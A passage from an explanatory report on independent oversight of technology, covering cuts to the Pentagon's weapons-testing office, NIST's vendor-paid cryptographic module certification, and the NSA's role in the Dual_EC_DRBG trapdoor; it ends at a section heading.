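The cuts also lowered the office's standing within the Pentagon. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which ranked them roughly equal to two-star generals in dealings with the military services. The reorganization eliminated those posts, and lower-ranking staff took on the deputies' duties alongside their own. GAO found that the senior deputies had also kept the office running when administrations and Directors changed.

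### Two months without the data

DOT&E has a legal right to the services' test records, but it relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit contractor, to run the central archive of test data. In early June 2025, IDA received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. IDA's president, retired Air Force general Norton Schwartz, told employees that the institute could not keep its workforce at its current size.

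GAO found that the work stoppage disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. Meanwhile, its action officers, who assess individual weapons, were trying to take over their departed colleagues' programs. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. The office's practical access depended on a contract that the department could end, so the department could disrupt that access without refusing anyone a document.

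### A shorter oversight list

DOT&E's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal year 2021 to 2024. It then shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 35 percent.

The staff cuts do not fully explain why the oversight list shrank. GAO found that some programs left because they had finished testing, others because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because DOT&E had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. But programs finish testing every year, and the list had not shrunk like this in the previous four years. The loss of staff probably influenced DOT&E's decisions about which programs to stop overseeing.

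Even with fewer programs to oversee, DOT&E had more programs per civilian position than before. It went from 265 programs and the 89 positions in GAO's table, or about three programs per position, to 173 programs and 45 positions, or almost four. Action officers told GAO that they had more programs to cover, programs in fields they did not know, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. GAO concluded that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a flaw the office missed.

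On August 5, 2025, Quade sent Warren an oversight list with 251 programs. Two days later, DOT&E posted a much shorter list, dated July 31, on its website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote that the timing raised concerns that the earlier answer was "purposely inaccurate". Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) gives the number of removed programs as 94 in one place and 99 in another. Removing 99 would leave 152, which is how many outside observers counted on the public list. GAO's totals are somewhat higher, perhaps because they include classified programs.

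Several of the removed programs involved missile warning, including a set of satellites and an upgraded early-warning radar. The two lawmakers said these could become part of Golden Dome, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). DOT&E had put Golden Dome itself on its oversight list in April, but by August Quade was saying only that the office would work with "relevant stakeholders" to determine the appropriate level of oversight.

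DOT&E also stopped overseeing operational testing of the XM7, the Army's new rifle, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025). The failures of an earlier Army rifle, the M16, were part of the case for creating the office.

### The middle-tier route

A program can also go without oversight because it was never added to the list. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster way of buying weapons that skips many of the traditional steps. Middle-tier programs are not in the major category that the testing laws cover automatically, so DOT&E oversees one only if the Director adds it to the list.

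A service that wants to avoid an independent test therefore has an incentive to choose the faster route. It could skip the test without getting a waiver or arguing with DOT&E over a test plan, as long as the Director did not designate the program. A short-staffed office is less likely to do so. DOT&E's action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier and other rapid prototyping efforts in this way. GAO did not report that any service had done so on purpose, and many programs may well use the route simply because it is faster.

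Before the cuts, Congress had tried to address the gap by giving DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programs. Yet in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15, about 14 percent of the total. One question GAO raised for lawmakers was whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programs and others outside the major category, such as some classified ones. Such a requirement would remove the incentive to pick a route for its lighter testing, but the office would need more staff.

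### The reports disappear from the website

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO (2026). Director Amy Henninger ordered the removal, and the office moved the reports to a network that requires a military access card, according to *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, an article on the news site Babel relaying a Bloomberg story. The reports were unclassified and, together with GAO's yearly assessments, had been the main public source on large weapons programs such as the F-35 fighter.

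The department called the removal a "proactive measure" for operational security. Babel said the specific worry was other countries using AI to find vulnerabilities in the reports. The concern has some merit because software can now combine scattered details from thousands of pages much faster than an analyst. But the office had written these reports for publication and kept classified details out of them, and foreign governments have had years to download copies. The removal was also incomplete, since the files were still available at their old addresses on the same website on August 17. POGO has since posted its own copies.

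POGO argues that the removal appears to break the law. Section 139 requires the Director to give Congress a version of the annual report that is unclassified and free of restrictions on sharing. Section 122a requires the Pentagon to make the reports it must give Congress available to the public. The case for public access rests mainly on Section 122a, because the duty in Section 139 is to Congress.

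Even if Congress continues to get every report, secret reports will probably have less effect. LaPlante said that in the past the office published its annual report, the press covered it, and Congress paid attention. After September 11, members of the public could at least ask for a printed copy.

In August 2026, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

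### What Congress did

Some Republicans also had doubts about the cuts. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, said in June 2025 that the cuts "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy" and that he had questions for Hegseth. The committee then ordered the GAO review in its report on the fiscal 2026 defense bill.

Section 904 of the final act requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that each year's budget request is enough for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties and pay for contracts with federally funded research centers, such as the IDA center that supports DOT&E. This addresses the right problem, because Hegseth had weakened the office by cutting its budget and staff. But "enough" is a matter of judgment, and Hegseth is also the official responsible for the request. A minimum number of staff would have been easier to enforce.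 Warren and Norcross argued in August 2026 that GAO's findings showed the department was not meeting the requirement.

In a statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending act, lawmakers also directed DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. DOT&E had not submitted the report as of May 2026, according to Military Times. In June it was still analyzing its workforce and workload.

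The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) takes up two of the problems that GAO raised. In the version that the House Armed Services Committee reported in June, Section 212 concerns the office's deputy directors, and Section 215 concerns a test data repository under the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. The repository could make the office less dependent on a contractor's archive.

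The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026. The Senate failed to bring its version to the floor, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against. In mid-September the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text, according to POGO (2026), so the provision on deputy directors was not yet law.

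## How are cryptographic modules certified, and who pays the laboratory?

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software inside a product that performs its encryption and holds the secret keys. It may be a chip in a USB drive or a library of code that an operating system shares. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has run the program with the Canadian government since 1995.

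The company that makes a cryptographic module chooses a private laboratory and pays it to test the module. NIST reviews the laboratory's report but does not do the testing itself. The agencies that will use the encryption therefore do not influence the result, but the developer is the laboratory's customer. The Pentagon's testing office has the opposite problem, because it belongs to the user.

### Why a buyer cannot see whether a module is sound

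An agency that buys an encrypted drive can check that the drive prompts for a password and that the stored data looks random, but badly encrypted data usually looks random too.

Suppose a module makes keys that are 128 bits long. There are 2^128 possible keys, and an attacker who tries a million a second would need about 10^25 years to try them all. Now suppose a programming error makes the module's random number generator always start from one of only 2^32 states. The keys are still 128 bits long and look random, but there are only about 4.3 billion of them, so the same attacker needs 72 minutes. The buyer would have to examine the code or a very large number of keys to notice.

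### The standard and its four levels

Laboratories test modules against Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. The first version took effect in 1994. The second, FIPS 140-2, came out in 2001, and the current version is FIPS 140-3. FIPS 140-2 has requirements in eleven areas, including key management, physical security and the tests a module must run on itself. For each requirement, a companion document lists what the vendor must supply and what the tester must check, so that different laboratories should reach the same result.

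The standard has four levels, and the vendor decides which one to aim for.

| Level | Main protection it adds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Approved algorithms and ordinary commercial components, with no special physical protection |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and a login for each type of operator |
| 3 | Resistance to physical intrusion, and a login for each individual operator |
| 4 | A protective envelope that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the keys |

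A level 1 software library and a level 4 hardware device can run the same encryption algorithm, so a higher level does not mean stronger encryption. The level 4 device also resists physical attacks such as drilling.

### From the laboratory to the certificate

The vendor first defines the module's boundary, meaning which parts of the product count as the module, and writes a public security policy that explains how to run the module in its approved mode. It then sends the module and its documents to an accredited laboratory "of its choice" (Vassilev, Feldman and Witte, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, 2014). A NIST accreditation program decides which laboratories qualify.

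If the module fails a requirement, the laboratory works with the vendor to fix the problem before sending anything to the government. When testing is complete, the laboratory submits its documents with a signed letter recommending validation. NIST therefore mostly sees modules that a laboratory has already judged compliant.

NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the remaining stages. NIST collects a fee and quickly checks the documents. The module then waits for reviewers from NIST or its partner, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency. The reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which may have to do more testing. After a final check, the program assigns a certificate number and adds the module to a public list.

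Intel's FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module, a hardware module, spent at least 341 days in this part of the process, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which uses daily copies of NIST's list.

| Stage | Began | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for review | June 7, 2025 | 250 |
| Under review | February 12, 2026 | 50 |
| Laboratory answering comments | April 3, 2026 | 40 |
| Program checking the answers | May 13, 2026 | 1 |

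Intel's module received certificate 5267 in May 2026. Not counting the laboratory's earlier testing, the module spent almost three quarters of the process waiting for its review to begin.

A certificate covers one version of a module and normally stays active for five years. It then becomes "historical", which means agencies should not put the module in new systems. NIST can also revoke a certificate, after which nobody may cite it as evidence of compliance.

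Anyone can report a suspected fault in a validated module. If NIST finds that the report is specific and has technical merit, it removes identifying details and forwards the report to the laboratory that tested the module, so the laboratory helps judge a complaint about its own work. If NIST and the laboratory confirm the fault, NIST may take the certificate off the active list and investigate the laboratory's methods.

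### A veto that agencies cannot waive

Before 2002, the CMVP had less power to keep unvalidated products out of federal agencies, because the Computer Security Act of 1987 let agencies waive mandatory federal standards. An agency that found the approved products too slow or expensive could legally avoid using them. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 replaced that law and contained no waiver provision, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. NIST now treats data protected by unvalidated encryption as unencrypted.

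This rule is much stronger than the Pentagon's report requirement, because an agency with an unvalidated module cannot satisfy the law with a test report.

Agencies still have some discretion. The requirement applies only once an agency has decided that data needs encryption. FIPS 140-2 also let agencies use modules approved for classified information instead of validated ones. The largest exception, which again leaves the user to judge the technology, is for historical modules. Agencies may still buy them for existing systems and, according to NIST's *Validated Modules*, may keep using them based on their own assessment of the risk.

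A vendor may call its product "compliant" merely because it believes the product meets the standard, even if the product has not been certified. A buyer has to look for a certificate number and check that the certificate covers the version on sale.

### What the testing catches

Vassilev and colleagues reported in 2014 that, according to CMVP staff, about half of the commercial modules vendors submitted to the laboratories had a security flaw. The program has an interest in showing that its testing is worthwhile, and the figure does not separate trivial flaws from disastrous ones. But even if only a fifth of the flawed modules had a serious flaw, that would be one in ten of all the modules submitted. Untested products are probably worse, because vendors chose to submit these modules for an expensive test that they wanted to pass.

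The figure also suggests that the laboratories test modules seriously. If they approved whatever customers sent them, the program's staff would have counted few flaws.

### What it misses

In November 2007, NIST posted a non-compliance notice on certificate 733, which covered a version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many products use. According to the OpenSSL project's security advisory, a coding error in the module's self-test kept the random number generator from collecting fresh random data. The generator started from values left over from the test instead, which made its output easier to predict. The standard requires modules to test themselves, so the flaw was in code written to satisfy the standard, and both a laboratory and the government's reviewers had passed the module.

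The second case involved Taiwan's smart identity cards, which citizens used to pay taxes, register cars and file immigration papers. In 2013 an international group of researchers worked out the secret keys on some of the cards, which would have let an attacker impersonate their owners. Vassilev and colleagues trace the fault to a factory error that left those cards running outside their validated mode, while cards in that mode worked properly.

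The program's defenders can fairly say that the validated configuration in Taiwan was sound, but cardholders were still exposed and could not tell which mode their cards were in.

These cases show that conforming to a standard is different from being secure. A certificate means that one version of a module met a list of requirements when it ran in a particular way. The standard has no requirements about the supply chain, so reviewers do not consider who owns the supplier or whether it is reliable. NIST also gives no assurance that a product uses its validated module correctly, so a messaging program could contain a flawless module and still send the password to the wrong person.

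Keeping a module certified can conflict with keeping it secure. When someone discovers a flaw in a validated module, the vendor should fix it quickly, but the repaired module is a different version, and the certificate may no longer cover it. NIST calls this a dilemma for federal users, who may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

### Does it matter that the vendor pays?

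Validation can cost more than $200,000 in total, including NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants, according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*. A vendor with a dozen products is a valuable customer and can take its next module to a different laboratory, so a laboratory with a reputation for strictness might lose business to a more lenient one.

The program has some defenses against this. NIST reviews the report on every module, and a laboratory that loses its accreditation loses the business. Under rules from 2007, NIST could also charge an extra fee if its review found a fault that the laboratory had missed, which suggests that laboratories did sometimes miss faults.

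But the reviewers work mainly from documents. If a laboratory skips a difficult test and writes that the module passed, its report may look the same as an honest one. The published process does not include a routine second test by someone the vendor did not hire.

The best evidence on this kind of arrangement comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, just as vendors choose and pay laboratories in the CMVP.

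The trial covered 473 plants, about half of which went into the treatment group. The researchers changed several things at once for that group:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians visited a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit, where few of the true readings were. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59 percent did. They therefore missed or concealed almost nine in ten violations. In the earlier numerical example, a less expert but honest tester becomes the better choice at a far lower rate than this.

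Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was modest, but it shows that lax auditing had been affecting how the plants behaved.

The trial is strong evidence that paying the inspector can corrupt an inspection, but weaker evidence about cryptographic laboratories. Unlike past smoke emissions, a module can be tested again years later, so a dishonest laboratory is more likely to be caught. Fixing a module is also often cheaper than installing pollution controls. A laboratory can tell the vendor about a coding error in private, wait for the repair and then write an honest report, and the vendor loses only some time. The high share of flawed modules suggests that this happens often.

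A laboratory is most tempted to be lenient when a flaw is expensive to fix, for example when it is in a chip that the vendor has already manufactured in large numbers. The laboratory might then read an ambiguous requirement generously. Such leniency seems quite likely, but systematic fraud on the scale of Gujarat does not.

The trial cannot show which of its changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The repeat measurements would be the easiest change for NIST to copy. It could send a random sample of modules to a second laboratory each year and pay for the work from the fees it already collects. It could also assign the first laboratory at random, although vendors would object, since some laboratories specialize and a vendor saves time with testers who know its products.

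### How long is the queue?

The waiting time before review has fallen sharply. The program's manager, David Hawes, told CyberScoop that the backlog was nearly two years in 2020. The move to FIPS 140-3 then made the backlog worse. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard since reviews began in 2022, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*.

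NIST responded by offering interim certificates to modules that vendors had submitted before 2024. These certificates lasted two years and followed a less rigorous review, as the testing laboratory atsec acknowledged in *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024). NIST issued more than 147 in roughly the first year. A long enough queue for a mandatory certification puts pressure on the tester to lower its standards, even if no user has asked for a waiver.

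In September 2025, 236 modules were still in process, with perhaps 15 people to handle them, according to conference slides by Lawlor (2025) of the testing laboratory Lightship Security. NIST planned to review some modules, such as level 1 software, more narrowly and to eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

It came close. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 182 modules on November 24, 2026, and gave the status of 174 of them.

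| Status | Modules |
| --- | --- |
| Under review | 72 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 50 |
| Program checking the answers | 20 |
| Laboratory correcting its submission after the first check | 15 |
| Waiting for review | 12 |
| Final check | 3 |
| Waiting for payment | 2 |

Of the 12 modules waiting for review, 8 had waited less than four weeks. The other 4 all came from the memory-chip maker SK hynix and had waited 11 to 16 months. The list does not include reasons for the delays, but a module cannot move to review until its laboratory has paid NIST's fee.

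The laboratories now account for much of the remaining delay. They had 65 of the 174 modules, and some laboratories had been answering comments since the beginning of the year, while no module had been under review for more than four months. Another 226 modules were still in laboratory testing in late November, a few of them since March 2024, according to NIST's *IUT List* (2026).

Certification can be slow even when the queue for review is short. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19, 2026, and six months later the program was still checking the laboratory's answers to its comments.

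The program is also issuing many more certificates. Judging by the certificate numbers, it issued about 180 in 2025 and about 490 in the first eleven months of 2026. The amount of work has grown less than the number of certificates, because many of the new ones are for modules based on one that the program had already validated. For instance, dozens of companies have their own certificates for versions of the same OpenSSL library.

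### The 2026 deadline

NIST set September 21, 2026, as the last day agencies could put FIPS 140-2 modules into new systems. After that date, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates, even recent ones, were to become historical. The deadline forced vendors to get new certificates from a program that was already behind. An agency whose supplier missed the date could keep its existing equipment but was not supposed to use it in new systems.

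In late November, NIST listed 771 active certificates, about one in seven of those ever issued, as certificate numbers had passed 5,600. The shorter list gives agencies fewer modules to choose from, but it also keeps them from building new systems on modules that nobody has reviewed for a decade.

### Automation and staffing

The old process required people to read hundreds of pages for each module, and NIST usually gave this work to junior staff. NIST then lost staff. Hawes told CyberScoop that the program had cut its backlog to about six months "in spite of the loss", and that the queue would have been shorter if the program had kept the people it lost. At that point, the latest 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days.

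NIST's long-term plan is to have software do more of the checking. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration system that takes in test results in a structured format and immediately flags inconsistencies that a human reviewer would otherwise have to find. The laboratory has to correct them before the system accepts the submission. This should reduce the rounds of comments, which now account for much of the delay.

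It is unclear how much automation has helped so far. A follow-up report in April 2026 still described tools that the team had demonstrated in a laboratory environment. The narrower reviews and the many certificates for near-copies of existing modules probably explain more of this year's improvement. Narrowing NIST's reviews also weakens the main check on laboratories that work for the vendors.

The automation project also explores the larger change of letting companies test their own modules. Celi and colleagues describe one concept in which a company could earn accreditation to do this and report the results directly to NIST. Its testers would have to meet the same kind of requirements as an outside laboratory. Automated checks could catch careless or inconsistent evidence, but they could not easily show whether someone ran the test honestly. Random retesting would become much more important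 because the developer would employ the tester rather than hire an outside laboratory.

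## How did a codebreaking agency influence the standards behind the certificates?

Laboratories test cryptographic modules against NIST's standards, so even an honest laboratory will certify a module whose weakness comes from the standard itself. This happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006. The NSA had contributed it and very probably knew a secret number that let the agency predict the generator's output.

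### Two missions in one agency

The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and it also protects the systems that carry classified American information. The two jobs conflict when an NSA analyst discovers a flaw in a program that both the Pentagon and a foreign ministry use. The agency can have the flaw fixed for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to read the ministry's messages. If the agency keeps it secret, any other country that finds the flaw can use it against the Pentagon.

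The NSA seems to have pursued both missions at once in the 1970s, when the government was preparing its first encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The best account is in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review with separate reports by several experts. The NSA improved some of the cipher's internal tables, which protected it from an attack that academic researchers discovered only much later. But it also argued for cutting the key from 64 bits to 56, which made searching all possible keys 256 times faster. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, knew of no technical reason for the cut.

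### The contest over civilian computers

The Defense and Commerce departments competed for control of communications security, as *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) recounts. In September 1984 President Reagan gave Defense the advantage by issuing the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It let the NSA's director "review and approve all standards" for the security of government computers and telecommunications, and run a center to certify systems.

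The directive covered some unclassified information as well as secrets. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, could issue computer security standards only if a steering group of senior officials approved them. The group included the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence but not the Secretary of Commerce, who was responsible for the bureau. Two years later, NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) set policy for such unclassified information across the federal government.

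Congress reversed this arrangement with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for protecting sensitive, unclassified information in federal computers. Under an earlier version of the U.S. Code, dating from the act, NIST was to draw on the NSA's guidelines only "to the extent that the Institute determines" that they suited this purpose. The President could overrule a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees.

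In March 1989 NIST gave back some of its new authority. Its acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum of understanding with the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989). The agreement set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review planned security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the President. Nobody could act on the matter in the meantime. NIST also agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without evaluating the systems again.

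Socolar (1989), in GAO's testimony *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that NIST appeared to have given the NSA more than the consulting role Congress intended. The NSA could take a dispute over a standard to the President before the Secretary of Commerce had issued the standard, and Congress might never hear about the dispute.

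NIST replied that the working group would look only at proposed research in new areas. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay projects that NIST wanted. A deadlock was a serious problem for NIST, which had standards to publish, but the NSA lost nothing by waiting. Socolar acknowledged that the agreement did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, so a determined Secretary could have kept control.

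A new White House directive in July 1990 dealt with national security systems. NIST (1991) told federal agencies that this directive and the 1987 act had clarified which agency did what. The two agencies revised their agreement in 2010. The new text still provided for a joint review before publication, but the passage Felten quotes from it no longer includes the appeal to the President or the freeze on action.

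### How someone could predict the generator

Anyone who can predict a module's random number generator can work out its keys. Dual_EC_DRBG produced its numbers with an elliptic curve, a curve whose points a computer can add together. Adding a point *Q* to itself *s* times, written *s* × *Q*, is easy even when *s* is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *Q* and the result.

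The standard published two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. The generator also kept a secret number *s*, its internal state. In slightly simplified form, it did two things in each round:

- It computed *s* × *Q* and released most of the result as random output.
- It computed *s* × *P* and used the result as its next state.

An outsider who sees the output cannot work back to *s*. But suppose that the person who chose the points first picked a secret number *d* and then set *P* = *d* × *Q*. In that case

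*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*.

The left side is the output multiplied by *d*, and the right side gives the next state. Anyone who knows *d* can therefore turn one output into the next state and calculate all the generator's later output.

The same relationship holds for ordinary numbers. If *Q* is 5 and *d* is 7, then *P* is 35. When the state is 3, the output is 3 × 5, or 15, and the next state is 3 × 35, or 105, which is also 15 × 7. Here anyone could find *d* by dividing 35 by 5. On the curve this kind of division is impractical, so the published points do not reveal *d*.

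The generator dropped 16 of the 256 bits in each result. An attacker had to try all 65,536 possible values for the missing bits, which a computer can do quickly. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a history of the algorithm by academic cryptographers, 32 bytes of output were enough for the attack. Security software often sends that much random data unencrypted when it opens a connection.

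### The warnings

The NSA contributed the generator to a committee of X9, which writes standards for the financial industry, and NIST based its own standard on the committee's work. In October 2004 NIST staff asked the security company Cygnacom where *P* and *Q* had come from. Cygnacom replied that the NSA had said not to talk about it.

By 2005, members of the X9 committee knew that whoever chose the points could have a trapdoor. In January of that year Certicom, a company with patents on elliptic-curve encryption, filed for a patent covering both the attack and ways to prevent it. Project Bullrun concludes from the patent filings that the NSA knew of the problem by 2005.

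In 2006 researchers found a different fault, a slight bias in the output. NIST could have fixed it by making the generator hold back more bits, which would also have closed the trapdoor. If the generator had held back half of the bits, for example, an attacker would have had 2^128 possibilities to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

NIST published the standard in June 2006. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the trapdoor at Crypto, a major cryptography conference. That November the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

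NIST staff later explained the mistake frankly to the Visiting Committee's experts. The staff had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one. At the time, NIST had no expert on elliptic curves and was concentrating on the algorithms it had contributed. In addition, the Defense Department was already using the generator in its original form.

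### What the certificates were worth

NIST made one concession to the critics by letting vendors generate their own points with a method that proved they were random. But NIST advised against this in the standard, and vendors still had to include the original points to get a certificate. NIST knew of nobody who had asked to validate different ones.

More than 50 validated modules included Dual_EC_DRBG. Many probably never used it, since the standard offered three other generators, but some versions of BSAFE, a commercial encryption library from the company RSA, used it by default.

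The laboratories could not have prevented this by being stricter, because a module with the NSA's points met the requirements, while one that offered the generator with only its own, safer points did not. The NSA influenced the results by helping to write the standard, although it did not employ the testers or pay the laboratories and had no vote on individual certificates. A separate certifier's independence is limited by the independence of the standard it applies, and none of the five dimensions of independence set out earlier covers who writes the standard. The Pentagon's testing office has some protection here because its Director has to approve the plan for each operational test.

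### What came out in 2013

On September 5, 2013, the *Guardian*, ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. One document described a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. NIST removed the algorithm from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014 (NIST, 2015) and published the final version in June 2015.

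Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the agency had created a trapdoor, and Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer on the same panel, was almost certain of it. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, however, saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt to weaken the algorithm.

The NSA had said that it generated the points in a secure, classified way and that changing them would waste existing investment. But Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, pointed out that two devices can communicate even when their random number generators use different points. NIST could therefore have allowed other points without breaking any equipment. The weak investment argument, the leaked program and the NSA's resistance to fixing the bias together make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

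There is less reason to suspect NIST. Felten believed its staff had acted in good faith. Preneel called NIST negligent but did not have enough information to decide whether it had been complicit.

The experts also disagreed about who was at risk. Rivest noted that only someone with the secret number could use the trapdoor, so the weakness did not automatically help other countries. Felten thought it exposed users to criminals and foreign intelligence services too. A later case supports Felten. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own point, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced that point with another. The intruder did not need the NSA's secret, because the product already contained a generator that allowed a trapdoor.

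The affair also cast doubt on other standards, including NIST's digital signature standard, which recommends 15 elliptic curves that the NSA generated from starting values it chose itself. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have found a weak curve by trying about a million starting values. There is no evidence that it did, and Preneel wrote that most experts believe the curves are sound. But NIST could have avoided the question by choosing the starting values itself in public.

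### The outside review and NIST's changes

NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee for the review in February 2014. The panel of seven experts worked for less than three months and did not see everything. The NSA sent nobody to the panel's meeting at NIST, and it was still deciding which of its communications with NIST could be released.

In July 2014 the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. Some of the experts wanted to go further. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, when NIST had only a handful. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA which other standards had weaknesses unknown to the public. If the NSA refused to answer, he wanted NIST to replace every standard that the NSA had heavily influenced and that lacked an accepted proof of security.

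Ellen Richey, Visa's chief legal officer, proposed treating the NSA like any other participant with a conflict of interest. NIST would record the NSA's involvement, disclose which parts the agency had written and get a second review of the agency's comments. NIST could also exclude the agency from final decisions about its own contributions. This seems more practical than Rivest's plan because it does not depend on the NSA's candor, and NIST would still get the agency's expertise.

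NIST adopted much of this advice. It put another $6 million into its work on cryptography and computer security, promised to disclose comments on drafts unless the law prevented it, and planned an appeals process for complaints that it had not followed its own procedures. Under NIST (2016), the rules that came out of the review, NIST names the NSA as the designer of any algorithm that NSA employees create, even if it cannot name the individuals. NIST also commits to making independent decisions.

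NIST's relationship with the NSA changed less. According to the 2016 rules, a memorandum of understanding still governs it, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. In *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, written about an earlier draft, the cryptographer Tanja Lange complained that NIST praised the NSA's work when it should have been promising change, and she asked NIST to limit the relationship to consultation. NIST promised to review the rules every five years, but in May 2026 the document history on its website still listed only the 2016 version.

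### What the law says now

The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, when it develops security standards for civilian federal systems. This is meant to avoid duplicated work and to make civilian standards compatible with those for national security systems. The section does not give the NSA the right to approve or block the standards. NIST submits them to the Secretary of Commerce, who issues them.

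The next section of the U.S. Code also guarantees the NSA a seat on an advisory board that reviews proposed standards. Around the time of the 2014 review, Representative Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the duty to consult the NSA, but the law still names the agency.

These legal limits would not have stopped NIST from adopting Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. The NSA had no legal veto then either, and NIST accepted the algorithm because it trusted the NSA and lacked the expertise to argue. The staff and money that NIST added after 2014 are probably a better protection than the law's wording, although later budget cuts could remove them.

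### The proposal to split the NSA

In December 2013, a review group that President Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks went further and proposed making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department (summarized in White House, 2013). The group also wanted to stop having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

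The group reasoned that the directorate was "not engaged in activities related to foreign intelligence". Tirole's work on officials' incentives, discussed earlier, suggests another reason. Ambitious officials in a combined agency have more to gain from attack than from defense, because an intercepted message can reach the President's desk, while nobody notices a break-in that good encryption prevented.

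The NSA instead announced in February 2016 that it would merge its defensive and intelligence-gathering arms. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016), a post on a blog critical of government surveillance, objected that the decision would shape the country's approach to cybersecurity for years and should not go only to the intelligence committees, which work mostly in secret. Snowden said that an agency that treated defense as an afterthought was "a National Spying Agency". In 2019 the NSA gave defense its own directorate again, but under the same director, so it still had both missions when it got its role in judging AI models.

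### The case for keeping attack and defense together

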